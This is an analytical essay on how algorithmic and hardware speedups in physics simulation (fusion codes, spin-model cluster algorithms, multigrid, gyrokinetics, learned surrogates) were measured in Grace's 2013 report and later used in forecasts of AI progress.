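# Algorithmic and hardware speedups in physics simulation as evidence about AI progress

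## The 2013 report and its data on physics simulation

Physicists use computers to simulate systems whose equations they cannot solve by hand, such as turbulence in a fusion reactor or a magnet losing its magnetism as it warms. These simulations run far faster than they did in the 1970s, partly because computers are faster (hardware progress) and partly because researchers found methods that reach the same answer in fewer steps (algorithmic progress). Artificial intelligence (AI) also advances through better hardware and algorithms, so people who try to forecast AI have taken an interest in how older kinds of software improved.

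In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a comparison of algorithmic and hardware progress by Katja Grace, a visiting fellow. In its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, MIRI defined algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware. Grace (2013) gathered data on Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true), game playing (chess and Go), the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (planning and scheduling problems) and machine learning.

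Grace wanted a clue to how an intelligence explosion might unfold. In this feedback loop, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which speed up the research again. Grace reasoned that if intelligence becomes a matter of software, the history of software may show how quickly it can improve. If algorithms reliably take between six months and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take that long too. The pattern of progress also matters. Large, rare insights would let one lucky group pull far ahead of its rivals, while steady small gains would keep the rivals close. Grace did not offer the historical rates as a forecast, since AI researchers could be more productive than human ones and would probably attract more money. Grace described the report as "a collection of first glances" at areas where improvement is easy to measure.

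The method was simple. Researchers' time and effort are hard to count, so Grace mostly recorded results. Satisfiability competitions run every program on the same hardware, and there the algorithmic gain shows directly. In other domains Grace took the total improvement and subtracted a rough estimate of what faster computers had contributed. The headline finding is that algorithmic gains were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. (AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a page from a forecasting research project, repeats the range "with low confidence".)

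Grace could not estimate hardware's share of progress in every domain, and for factoring it was unclear. Grace put the share at about half for chess, Go and physics simulation, though the chess estimates were very noisy. Physics simulation is therefore one of the few domains that bear directly on the report's headline finding, though it fills only about a page.

### Counting in orders of magnitude

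Speedups from hardware and algorithms multiply. If computers become a thousand times faster and a new algorithm needs a thousandth of the steps, a simulation runs a million times faster. Subtraction can't show how much of that gain each one contributed, because removing either leaves only a thousandth of the speed. Orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, do add. Three from hardware and three from algorithms make six, so each accounts for half. When the shares are equal, then, a thousandfold gain from hardware means a millionfold gain in total.

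At the lower end of Grace's range, algorithms contribute half as many orders of magnitude as hardware. The same thousandfold hardware gain is then combined with an algorithmic gain of about 32-fold, for a total of about 32,000-fold, and algorithms account for a third of the progress in orders of magnitude. Across Grace's full range, their share is between a third and a half.

The choice of scale affects how algorithmic gains compare with hardware gains. In the report's chapter on operations research, Grace cites an algorithmic speedup of 3,300 and a hardware speedup of 1,600 for one class of linear programming problems. As raw factors, the algorithmic speedup is about twice the hardware speedup, but in orders of magnitude it is only about 10 percent larger (3.5 compared with 3.2).

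### The fusion figure

Grace's evidence on physics is one figure and one quotation, both from the second volume (dated 2004) of the US Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003). Grace cites it under the name of David Keyes, a computational mathematician.

The figure concerns magnetic-confinement fusion, the attempt to get energy from a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, by holding it in place with magnetic fields. It plots "effective sustained speed", the speed an old code would need to match what a new code achieves on the hardware of its day. For example, if a machine performs 10 billion arithmetic operations a second (10 gigaflops) and runs a code that needs only a hundredth of the operations its predecessor needed, the effective speed is 1,000 gigaflops.

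Grace notes that the figure came with little explanation. According to her, the straight blue line shows hardware improvements, and the other lines "appear to correspond" to progress from other causes in somewhat different applications. On this reading, effective speed grew exponentially, and other improvements contributed about as much to the growth as hardware did. Grace's summary describes "a variety of physics simulations", but the applications are all within one field, fusion.

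The figure had already appeared in October 2003, before the 2004 volume, in a paper by Stephen Jardin, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Jardin (2003), *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*, was the output of the plasma group at a Department of Energy workshop held that June, the Science Case for Large-scale Simulation (SCaLeS). The 2003 text adds little. Jardin writes that advances in formulation and algorithms had complemented faster hardware, and that together they had vastly improved on what was possible 30 years before. He gives no run times or test problems beside the figure from which a reader could recalculate the curves, so Grace's finding of rough equality rests on reading the graph.

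The workshop was held to find out what scientists would do with more computing power. As Keyes describes it in *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, the department's Office of Science asked more than 300 computational scientists what they would do with a hundred or a thousand times more. Their answers went to the director of that office, who could act on them. Jardin argued that complete models of planned fusion experiments would need 100 to 10,000 times more effective speed, and that the past rate of growth had to continue to meet such demands. The figure of past growth gave a reason to think it could. Jardin estimated that a team of physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists to write the software would cost about $20 million a year for 5 to 15 years, or $100 million to $300 million in total, on top of the cost of hardware. The graph was a good argument for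 funding this team because it showed that better algorithms had gained as much as better machines.

Seeking funding doesn't make the figure wrong, and Jardin knew the field's codes at first hand. But an advocate would naturally choose the fusion codes that had improved the most. Grace wrote that the volume had an "apparent agenda" of encouraging support for such projects and that its examples were probably chosen to show progress. She used it as her example of a source whose motives readers should consider, and advised them to treat many estimates of this kind as optimistic rather than representative.

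The report's chapter on satisfiability gives some idea of how much the choice of problems can affect measured progress. Programs improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, but significantly faster in retrospective surveys, which used problems chosen afterwards. The fusion figure is also retrospective, and there are no competition results to check it against.

### The quotation on model magnets

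The quotation comes from the volume's chapter on nanoscience and concerns spin models, which are simple models of magnets. According to the quotation, the physicist David Landau observed that algorithms had usually done more for the field than computing power had. It also reports that between 1970 and 1995, faster computers alone would have sped up these simulations by three orders of magnitude, and better theory and algorithms added another seven.

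The thousandfold gain over 25 years is about ten doublings, or one every 30 months. The gain of ten million times is a little over 23 doublings, or one every 13 months. Together, the two gains made simulations ten billion times faster, with a doubling every nine months. Algorithms account for 70 percent of the doublings.

A ratio of seven to three makes the algorithmic gain 233 percent as large as the hardware gain, well above the 100 percent at the top of the report's headline range. Grace introduces the quotation as anecdotal, and her physics finding of "roughly half" is evidently based on the fusion figure instead. Still, the quotation is the only passage in her physics section with explicit numbers for both causes, and those numbers do not agree with the conclusion.

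Cluster algorithms are the obvious candidate for the ten-million-fold speedup, although the quotation does not name the methods. The standard spin model, the Ising model, is a grid of spins that each point up or down, with neighbours tending to align. A simulation has to produce many independent arrangements typical of a given temperature. The older Metropolis algorithm updates one spin at a time, flipping it or leaving it according to how the flip would change the energy.

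Barkema and Newman (1997), in *New Monte Carlo algorithms for classical spin systems*, explain why flipping one spin at a time becomes slow near the critical temperature, at which the magnet loses its overall magnetism. Near this temperature, aligned spins form patches as large as the grid. Single flips change a patch gradually at its edges, so its boundaries move slowly and at random. The number of sweeps through the grid needed to reach an independent arrangement grows as L^z, where L is the width of the grid and z is about 2.17 for a two-dimensional grid. Each sweep visits L² spins, so the total work grows as about L^4.17, and doubling the width multiplies the work by about 18.

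Cluster algorithms flip whole patches at once. The version that Ulli Wolff proposed in 1989, building on work by Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang from 1987, runs as follows:

1. Pick a spin at random as the seed of a cluster.
2. Look at each neighbour that points the same way, and add it to the cluster with probability P = 1 − e^(−2J/kT), where J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant.
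3. Do the same for the neighbours of every spin added, until no candidates remain.
4. Flip the entire cluster.

The formula for P makes the method exact. Flipping a cluster changes the energy only along its edge. If the flip breaks m aligned pairs and creates n new ones, the energy changes by 2J(m − n). The chance of growing this cluster, divided by the chance of growing it in the reverse move, is (1 − P)^(m−n). With the chosen P, this equals e^(−2J(m−n)/kT), the ratio that thermal equilibrium requires. The program can therefore accept every flip and still visit each arrangement with the right frequency.

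*Monte Carlo methods for massively parallel computers* (2017) gives z as about 0.14 for the Swendsen–Wang algorithm and 2.17 for Metropolis, so the speedup on a grid L spins wide grows roughly as L^2.03. For a grid 4,096 spins wide, the speedup is about 20 million, comparable to the total increase in computing power over the preceding 40 years. A specialist could therefore arrive at a figure of seven orders of magnitude in good faith.

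But the speedup depends heavily on the problem. By the same formula, it is about 11,000 on a grid 100 spins wide and reaches ten million only at a width of about 2,800. The formula also assumes that the two methods would take about the same computer time on the smallest grids. Ito and Kohring's *Cluster vs. Single-Spin Algorithms* instead compared the computer time each method needed for a given statistical accuracy. In two dimensions, the cluster method became more efficient only at widths between 70 and 300 spins. The low end was typical of workstations and the high end of vector computers, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. If the advantage grows from those break-even points at the rate the exponents imply, the speedup on a grid 4,096 spins wide is roughly 200 to 4,000. This is a crude extrapolation from older machines, but even the top of that range is several thousand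 times smaller than 20 million.

The speedup also depends on temperature. Barkema and Newman found that well above or below the critical point, the Metropolis algorithm is slightly faster than Wolff's, because patches no longer obstruct it and its steps are simpler. The famous gain applies to large grids near the critical temperature. Physicists care a great deal about that temperature, so the gain is valuable, but it is not an average over the simulations people run.

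The dates also fit poorly with a steady doubling every 13 months. If cluster algorithms supplied most of the seven orders of magnitude, most of the gain came within a few years in the late 1980s. Grace found that algorithmic improvements tend to be incremental and to form fairly smooth curves on the scale of years. Spin models seem to be an exception, and one this large is some evidence that single insights can produce sudden jumps.

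### Two meanings of hardware progress

The hardware half of the comparison is also unsettled, like the algorithmic half, because "faster computing" can mean either more speed per dollar or more total speed in the machines scientists use. Total speed also rises when laboratories spend more and run more processors at once.

The quotation attributes its three orders of magnitude to Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Three orders of magnitude over 25 years is a doubling every 30 months, which is slower than the usual estimate. *Theory and modeling in nanoscience* (McCurdy, Stechel and colleagues, 2002), the report of an earlier Department of Energy workshop, gives a doubling time of 18 months for the computing power of a single chip, which amounts to five orders of magnitude over 25 years. Computing power per chip is a fair proxy for speed per dollar if the price of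 a chip stays roughly constant.

Total speed grew even faster. McCurdy and colleagues compared winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for record performance in scientific computing. The winning speed rose from 1 gigaflops in 1988 to 11,000 in 2001, doubling roughly every 12 months. Keyes, in *Terascale Optimal PDE Solvers*, calculated that the prize-winning speeds had grown 25 times more than Moore's law could explain. Doubling every 18 months for 13 years would have multiplied speed by about 400, but it actually increased by a factor of about 10,000. Most of the difference came from parallel computing. Keyes (2007) lists the 1988 winner as running on 8 processors and the 2006 winner on 131,072.

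The spin-model result falls either far outside Grace's range or inside it, depending on which of these measures is used. The table below keeps the seven orders of magnitude for algorithms and changes only the hardware figure. Its last row assumes, for illustration, that the 1988–2001 pace held for the whole period from 1970.

| Measure of hardware progress | Orders of magnitude, 1970–1995 | Algorithmic gain as a percentage of hardware gain |
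|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as in the quotation | 3 | 233 |
| Power of a single chip, doubling every 18 months | 5 | 140 |
| Total speed of record machines, at the 1988–2001 pace | 7.8 | 90 |

Neither Grace nor Jardin says what the blue line in the fusion figure measures. The figure plots effective gigaflops, so the line most likely shows the total speed of the machines that fusion researchers used. If so, algorithms kept pace with computers that were getting faster partly because buyers paid for more processors, and a comparison with speed per dollar would put the algorithmic share above one half.

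## What counts as an algorithmic speedup in a fusion code

A later version of the fusion figure supports reading its hardware line as total speed. *Coarse Grained Roadmap for M3D Development* (Jardin and Keyes, 2007) labels the line with the machines that fusion researchers used, from a Cray YMP to 1,000 processors of a later supercomputer. It also lists the other improvements in one kind of code: partially implicit and semi-implicit time steps, high-order elements and better linear solvers. These give roughly the same answer with less arithmetic, so they clearly fit the definition of algorithmic progress. But researchers also speed up simulations by simplifying the equations, rewriting programs for new chips or training neural networks to imitate a solver, and it is less clear whether those gains count.

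### Why plasmas are expensive to simulate

An electron in a fusion plasma circles a magnetic field line in about 10^-11 seconds, while the plasma as a whole can take minutes or longer to settle. Physics Today's *Integrated simulation of fusion plasmas* puts the range of time scales at about 15 orders of magnitude. A program that followed every electron orbit through a 1,000-second discharge (one run of the device) would need at least 10^14 time steps. Howard (2016) puts the range of relevant lengths at four to five orders of magnitude.

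No single code covers everything that happens in a fusion plasma. Jardin (2005), in *Towards Comprehensive Simulation of Fusion Plasmas*, describes four families of codes, one each for the radio waves that heat the plasma, small-scale turbulence, instabilities as large as the device, and the slow evolution of a whole discharge. Codes for large instabilities treat the plasma as an electrically conducting fluid, divide it into cells, and advance it in time steps.

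The simplest such code is explicit, meaning that it computes the next state of each cell directly from the current state of its neighbours. Its time step must be shorter than the time the fastest wave takes to cross a cell, or small errors grow until they overwhelm the solution. In three dimensions, halving the cell width therefore requires eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, or 16 times the work.

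Jardin and Keyes estimated what this would mean for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in southern France. They started from CDX-U, a small tokamak whose plasma cross-section has a radius of 22 centimetres, compared with 2 metres in ITER. ITER's hotter plasma conducts electricity better, so instabilities develop in thinner layers, 0.08 millimetres thick instead of 2 millimetres. A uniform grid fine enough for those layers has 3 × 10^13 cells and needs time steps of 7 × 10^-12 seconds. Multiplying the number of cells by the number of time steps gives 6 × 10^24 points for ITER and 6 × 10^12 for CDX-U, a difference of 12 orders of magnitude.

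### The roadmap to ITER

Keyes and Jardin expected to close the gap within a decade. Sipics (2006), in *Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers*, reported their forecast:

| Source of speedup | Orders of magnitude | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel computing | 1.5 | More processors work at once |
| Better processors | 1.5 | Each processor is faster and wastes less time |
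| Adaptive grids | 4 | Small cells only where the plasma changes sharply |
| Higher-order elements | 1 | Fewer cells for the same accuracy |
| Field-line-following coordinates | 1 | A coarser grid along the magnetic field |
| Implicit time steps | 3 | Far fewer steps |

Keyes scored hardware at 3 and software at 9, an algorithmic share of 75 percent. In the fusion figure, the algorithmic share of past speedups is about half.

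The largest item, adaptive grids, rests on a short calculation. It assumes that the thin layers fill 1 percent of the plasma and that cells elsewhere can be 100 times wider in each direction. The other 99 percent then needs about a millionth of the cells in the uniform grid. Inside the layers, cells have to be thin in only one direction and can be 100 times wider in the other two. This region therefore also needs about a millionth of the original total. Together, the two regions need 500,000 times fewer cells than the uniform grid, but Jardin and Keyes counted a reduction of only 10,000 times. They had one demonstration of a gain that size. A simulation of a fuel pellet entering a plasma used 113,408 cells, about 9,500 times fewer than the 1.07 billion in a uniform grid of the same resolution, with 1,024 cells on each side.

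Higher-order elements use a more complex curve to describe how the plasma varies within each cell. With a second-order method the error shrinks as h², where h is the spacing between points, and with a fourth-order method it shrinks as h⁴. An error of 1 in 10,000 takes about 100 points per dimension with the second-order method and 10 with the fourth-order one, or a million points versus a thousand in three dimensions. The roadmap attributes only one order of magnitude of speedup to higher-order elements. This is sensible because each element requires more arithmetic and, as Keyes told Sipics, the best equation solvers work much less well with them. The gain also depends on the grid size. For one two-dimensional problem, Jardin and Keyes calculated that high-order elements cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 1.7 on a grid 10 elements wide and 440 on a grid 1,000 elements wide.

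Field-line-following coordinates align a code's grid with the tokamak's magnetic field. Disturbances vary quickly across the field but slowly along it, so the grid can be much coarser along the field. Jardin and Keyes cite a hundredfold saving in GTC, a turbulence code, but again they use a lower figure in their count, a factor of ten.

Implicit methods find the next state by solving equations in which that state appears on both sides. This keeps errors under control even with long steps. The fastest waves in ITER are up to a million times faster than the changes physicists want to study, so an implicit code could take a million times fewer steps. If each step takes a thousand times as much computation, the net saving is a factor of 1,000. In the 2007 slides, Jardin and Keyes allowed still longer steps with the same computation per step and got a factor of 100,000. An implicit code no longer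 follows the fast waves accurately, so it agrees with the explicit code only on the slow motion. Physicists usually accept that, but it means even a textbook algorithmic speedup depends on which part of the answer they need.

The calculations in the slides add up to about 14 orders of magnitude from algorithms, which would make the forecast of nine conservative, but the savings may overlap. The adaptive-grid calculation already assumes that cells can be long in two directions, and the field-following grid saves points for a similar reason.

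The baseline is a bigger problem. PPPL's *Required Resources*, an undated slide from Jardin's laboratory, also estimates the cost of explicit simulations on uniform grids, but with a different formula. It gives about 10^10 points for CDX-U and 10^17 for ITER, a gap of seven orders of magnitude instead of 12. That difference of five orders is larger than the whole contribution expected from hardware.

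The codes of 2007 were also better than this baseline. The latest M3D simulation of CDX-U used 500,000 elements and 400,000 steps, or about 2 × 10^11 points, 30 times fewer than the brute-force estimate for the same device (though Jardin and Keyes thought the grid was probably too coarse). Their version of the fusion figure also lists partially implicit and semi-implicit steps among past improvements, so adding the roadmap's nine orders of magnitude to the gains in the figure would count some of the same progress twice. The nine orders are measured from a brute-force calculation, and the improvement left to make over the best codes of the day was probably a good deal smaller.

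### What became of the forecast

Sipics set a deadline of a decade, which would be 2016, while the 2007 slides allowed 10 to 15 years. The hardware part was plausible. Keyes (2007), in *Petaflop/s, seriously*, noted that the largest machine already had 2^17 processors and that fluid codes for fusion used about 2^12, so the 1.5 orders of magnitude from parallel computing were available to codes that could use the extra processors.

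Physicists also built some of the software. Jardin (2010) reported that implicit tokamak codes handled 10 million to 100 million unknowns and had run on more than 12,000 processors. By 2012, M3D-C1, a successor to M3D, used fully implicit time steps, so wave speed no longer limited the step size (Jardin, Ferraro and colleagues, *Multiple Timescale Calculations of Sawteeth and Other Global Macroscopic Dynamics*).

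In a worksheet for a review of computing needs up to 2014, Jardin wrote that all calculations of ITER-sized tokamaks were still under-resolved, meaning their grids were too coarse. Sovinec and Jardin, in undated slides, estimated that raising the simulated plasma's Lundquist number, which rises with its conductivity, 10- to 100-fold would take about 200 million processor hours. None of these documents measures the total speedup since 2006 or reports a fully resolved ITER simulation, so I can't tell from them whether the forecast came true. The roadmap is safest to use as a record of what two experts thought possible.

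### The gain depends on the size of the problem

Fluid codes for tokamaks spend most of their running time solving elliptic equations, in which the solution at each point depends on conditions everywhere else. The standard example is Poisson's equation, ∇²u = f, which gives the electric potential u produced by a distribution of charge f. The first volume of the Department of Energy report uses this equation, on a grid of n × n × n cells, to compare speedups from algorithms with speedups from hardware.

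In 1947 the preferred method was banded elimination, which removes the unknowns from the equations one at a time. If the program numbers the n³ unknowns plane by plane, each equation links only unknowns within about n² places of each other. Removing one unknown then changes about n² × n² coefficients, so removing all n³ takes about n⁷ operations.

Multigrid, which reached its full form in 1984, starts from a guess and improves it. Averaging over neighbouring points quickly removes errors that vary from one point to the next, but barely reduces broad, smooth ones. The program therefore moves the remaining problem to a grid with twice the spacing, where a broad error spans fewer points, and repeats the process on coarser and coarser grids. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the one before, so all of them together take only about 8/7 as much work as the finest. The total work is proportional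 to n³. Any method has to compute n³ values, so only the constant factor can still be improved.

Leaving constants aside, the speedup is n^7/n³, or n⁴. Keyes compared it with 36 years of Moore's law, which at one doubling every 18 months gives 24 doublings, or a factor of about 17 million. At n = 64 the two gains are exactly equal, because 64⁴ is 2^24. On other grids they are not:

| Grid width n | Algorithmic speedup | Hardware speedup | Algorithmic share of progress |
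|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66,000 | 17 million | 40% |
| 64 | 17 million | 17 million | 50% |
| 256 | 4.3 billion | 17 million | 57% |

The Department of Energy report acknowledges that algorithms matter more than hardware for larger problems, but its graph shows an equal split because it uses n = 64. Faster computers also let scientists run larger problems, on which the same algorithm gives a larger speedup. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, describes a survey of algorithms for 113 computing problems. For inputs of a billion items, 43 percent of the algorithms improved faster than Moore's law, though more than half had seen no substantial improvement. For inputs of a thousand items, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware.

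A single benchmark doesn't show this dependence. The best-known example is in *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's science advisers. It cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, and attributes a factor of 1,000 to hardware and 43,000 to algorithms, but those figures are for one model of one size.

### Changing the equations

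Much of the speed of turbulence codes comes from a change in the physics they simulate. A full description of a plasma gives the number of particles at each position and velocity, which takes three dimensions of space and three of velocity. Charged particles spiral around magnetic field lines. Gyrokinetic codes average over the angle of this rotation and follow the centre of each spiral, which leaves five dimensions.

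Using five dimensions instead of six greatly reduces the computation. A recent set of gyrokinetic simulations used a grid of 32 × 8 × 16 × 85 × 32 points, about 11 million. A sixth dimension with only 16 points would raise that to 178 million, and the code would also need much shorter time steps to follow the rotation. But the five-dimensional equation is valid only for changes much slower than the rotation, and more computing won't make it reproduce faster ones.

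Whether gyrokinetics counts as algorithmic progress depends on the task. If the task is to predict how much heat turbulence carries out of the plasma, gyrokinetics gives a useful answer with far less computing, and I would count it, provided that experiments or fuller simulations confirm the answer. It does not count as a faster way to solve the six-dimensional equation, because the code solves a different one. Jardin and Keyes excluded such changes from their 12 orders of magnitude and mentioned new sets of equations only as a further possibility. However, Jardin's 2003 paper credited past gains to "formulation" as well as algorithms, so the fusion figure may include some of these changes.

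Quasilinear models simplify further by dropping the term through which turbulent waves interact and replacing its effect with a rule fitted to full simulations. They are fast enough for routine use, but they leave out zonal flows, which are bands of plasma flow that break up eddies and so limit the turbulence. Part of the speedup therefore comes from accepting a less accurate answer.

### Rewriting code for new chips

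Graphics processors do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, but code written for older machines must be changed to take advantage of them. Keyes (2016), in *Algorithmic Adaptations to Extreme Scale*, points out that methods now considered optimal assume that arithmetic takes more resources than using memory. On modern chips the reverse is closer to the truth, since reading a number from main memory takes about 50 times as much energy as a multiplication and addition. One of Keyes's examples, a method for factoring matrices, outperforms competing methods on graphics processors despite doing more arithmetic, so judging it by its operation count would make it look like a step backwards.

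Such cases also make it hard to divide the credit. *For What Should the Bell Toll?*, a 2025 talk by Keyes, lists the peak speeds of successive Nvidia chips. From the H100 to the B200, the peak speed of matrix arithmetic fell from 67 to 40 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, but rose from about 990 to 2,250 trillion on less precise 16-bit numbers. Suppose a code runs at these peak speeds, and a new algorithm lets it switch from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers throughout without losing the accuracy its users need. The new algorithm on the new chip is then 34 times faster than the old algorithm on the old chip.

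The algorithm's share of that speedup depends on the order of the changes. If the chip comes first, the code slows to 0.6 times its old speed, and the algorithm then makes it 56 times faster. If the algorithm comes first, it makes the code 15 times faster, and the chip then makes it another 2.3 times faster. Measured in orders of magnitude, the algorithm's share is 115 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second. Real codes mix precisions and rarely reach peak speed, and Keyes's applications come from fields such as climate statistics and genetics, not fusion. But the example shows that the speedup can be cleanly split between hardware and algorithms only if the algorithm gives the same speedup on both machines.

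### Learned surrogates and weak baselines

A surrogate is a model trained to imitate a simulation that takes much more compute to run. In *GyroSwin*, Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025) built one for gyrokinetic turbulence. Their neural network takes the five-dimensional state of the plasma and predicts the next snapshot, then uses that prediction as the next input. They ran 255 simulations with a conventional code, GKW, trained the network on up to 241 of them and tested it on 11 others, five of which lay outside the range of the training data. They report that GyroSwin is about 1,000 times faster than GKW.

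GyroSwin also predicted heat transport well. On test cases within the training range, the smallest version trained on the full set had a typical error of about 16, compared with 89 for a quasilinear model and about 120 for a prediction of no heat transport. With only 48 training simulations, however, GyroSwin's error was 47, slightly worse than the 44 of a much simpler statistical fit. Paischer and colleagues acknowledge that errors build up as the network takes its own predictions as input. Their simulations also treated electrons in a simplified way, and the network skips the early phase in which turbulence develops.

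The thousandfold speedup leaves out the compute used to generate the training data. If each GyroSwin run takes a thousandth of the compute of a GKW run, GyroSwin makes up for the 255 GKW simulations it was trained on only after about 255 further runs, and later still once the compute for training is included. Designers who need thousands of similar runs could still save a lot of compute, but GKW would be the better choice for someone who needs only ten.

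Such claims have a poor record in a neighbouring field. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They found 82 such articles available by April 2023, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. They judged each of these 76 claims by two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard solver can also run faster on a coarser grid, and the standard method must be efficient for the problem.

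Of the 76 articles, 60 (79 percent) broke at least one rule. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine cases the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the old one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. One claimed speedup fell from 1,000 times to 7 times, and another solver with a claimed speedup of 1,000 times was 10 times slower than the standard method.

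The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The review also excluded very high-dimensional equations, and GyroSwin appeared after the search ended. The first rule still applies to GyroSwin, because GKW, which produced its training data, could also run faster on a coarser grid with some loss of accuracy. A fair test would coarsen GKW's grid until its error in heat transport matched GyroSwin's, then compare their speeds.

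## How the comparison entered estimates of AI progress

AI forecasters have mostly used Grace's report for its headline finding that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains. The fusion figure is part of the evidence for that finding, but forecasters' main uses of the report do not rely on the figure itself.

### Who used the report, and which part of it

Grace made the first inference, estimating the length of an intelligence explosion from the time algorithms take to become twice as good. Her range of six months to five years for this doubling time was hypothetical and covered algorithms in general, so physics mattered only as one of six domains. A simple model shows why the doubling time and the length of the explosion might be similar. Suppose each doubling takes the same amount of research and makes AI researchers twice as fast. If the first doubling takes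 a time T, the second takes T/2 and the third T/4, and the total approaches 2T as the doublings continue. With T between six months and five years, the explosion takes one to ten years, and the first doubling takes half of that time.

The model assumes that doublings don't get harder. Later work drops this assumption by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses r for the ratio of the first growth rate to the second. In many models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. The physics data aren't enough to calculate r, because neither the fusion figure nor the magnet quotation comes with a measure of the research effort behind the gains.

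*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) cited only the headline result, in a discussion of how hardware and software interact. Two of these interactions make it harder to separate hardware progress from algorithmic progress, as Grace does. Better software can let a program use more processors at once, and faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms sooner. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore be a delayed effect of hardware.

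Physics appears by name in Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a study from the AI company OpenAI. They listed physics simulation among Grace's domains, quoted her headline and repeated her warning that the estimates are probably optimistic. But the only domain they examined again was mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem. There, programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, or about 19 doublings, while Moore's law made hardware about 1,500 times more efficient, or between 10 and 11 doublings. The algorithmic gain was thus about 185 percent as large as the hardware gain, well above Grace's range. (The head of a company that sells such programs designed the benchmark, so it has the same weakness as the fusion figure.)

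Later in the paper, Hernandez and Brown suggest that AI may have its own algorithmic version of Moore's law. They cite chess, Go, satisfiability and operations research as precedents, on the grounds that these, like AI, are all optimisation problems. They leave out physics simulation, which they had listed earlier.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast used numbers from the report. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much compute. Because better algorithms reduce the compute required every year, this meant estimating how long the requirement takes to halve.

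Cotra started from two sets of halving times, one from Hernandez and Brown and the other from AI researcher Paul Christiano's summary of Grace's report. Cotra then lengthened them, using a halving time of about two and a half years in the forecast. One reason was that both sources covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come as a side effect of work on other tasks. Such progress might also require separate advances in language, vision and motor control. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

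The physics data probably had little influence on the halving time Cotra chose, since Grace's physics section gives no halving time for the fusion codes. The magnet quotation implies a halving time of about 13 months, but this is much shorter than Cotra's.

### What the precedent predicts

Grace's headline finding can be used to predict the rate of algorithmic progress from the rate of hardware progress. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, algorithmic gains of the same size mean that algorithmic efficiency also doubles every two years. Gains half as large, counted in orders of magnitude, mean a doubling every four years. Efficiency therefore grows 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year across this range. Cotra's halving time of two and a half years is equivalent to 1.3-fold a year, in the middle of the range.

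Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI as a reduction in training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against training compute. A better algorithm shifts the whole curve to the left because the same capability takes less compute, and the size of the shift measures the progress.

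Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet scored 79.1 percent on ImageNet, a test in which a program has five guesses at what a picture shows. They trained later networks until each reached that score and counted the operations. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as many operations per pass.

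A 44-fold gain in seven years is about 1.7-fold a year, which is faster than the prediction. The figure is somewhat sensitive to when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet came within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, or about fourfold a year. They thought their method understated progress because it counts gains only after a system first reaches a capability, which leaves out the algorithms that made the capability possible.

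Estimates for language models are even higher. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They fitted a statistical model to the results of language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger models and more data. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), they found that the compute needed for a given accuracy of prediction fell to about a third each year, which means it halved every seven to eight months.

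Accuracy at predicting text isn't the same as ability to do useful work. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and a different group of colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score was falling about sixfold a year. Their measure can also capture gains from later stages of training, which may partly explain why this estimate is higher than the one based on text prediction. At this rate, the compute needed halves in under five months, compared with six months at the fast end of Grace's hypothetical range.

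*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, which also published Grace's report, puts the rate much higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This is the rate of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls after someone first achieves it. The estimate depends heavily on a few starting points, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute. Later models look very efficient when compared with these. The estimate may be right for catch-up progress, but it is a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

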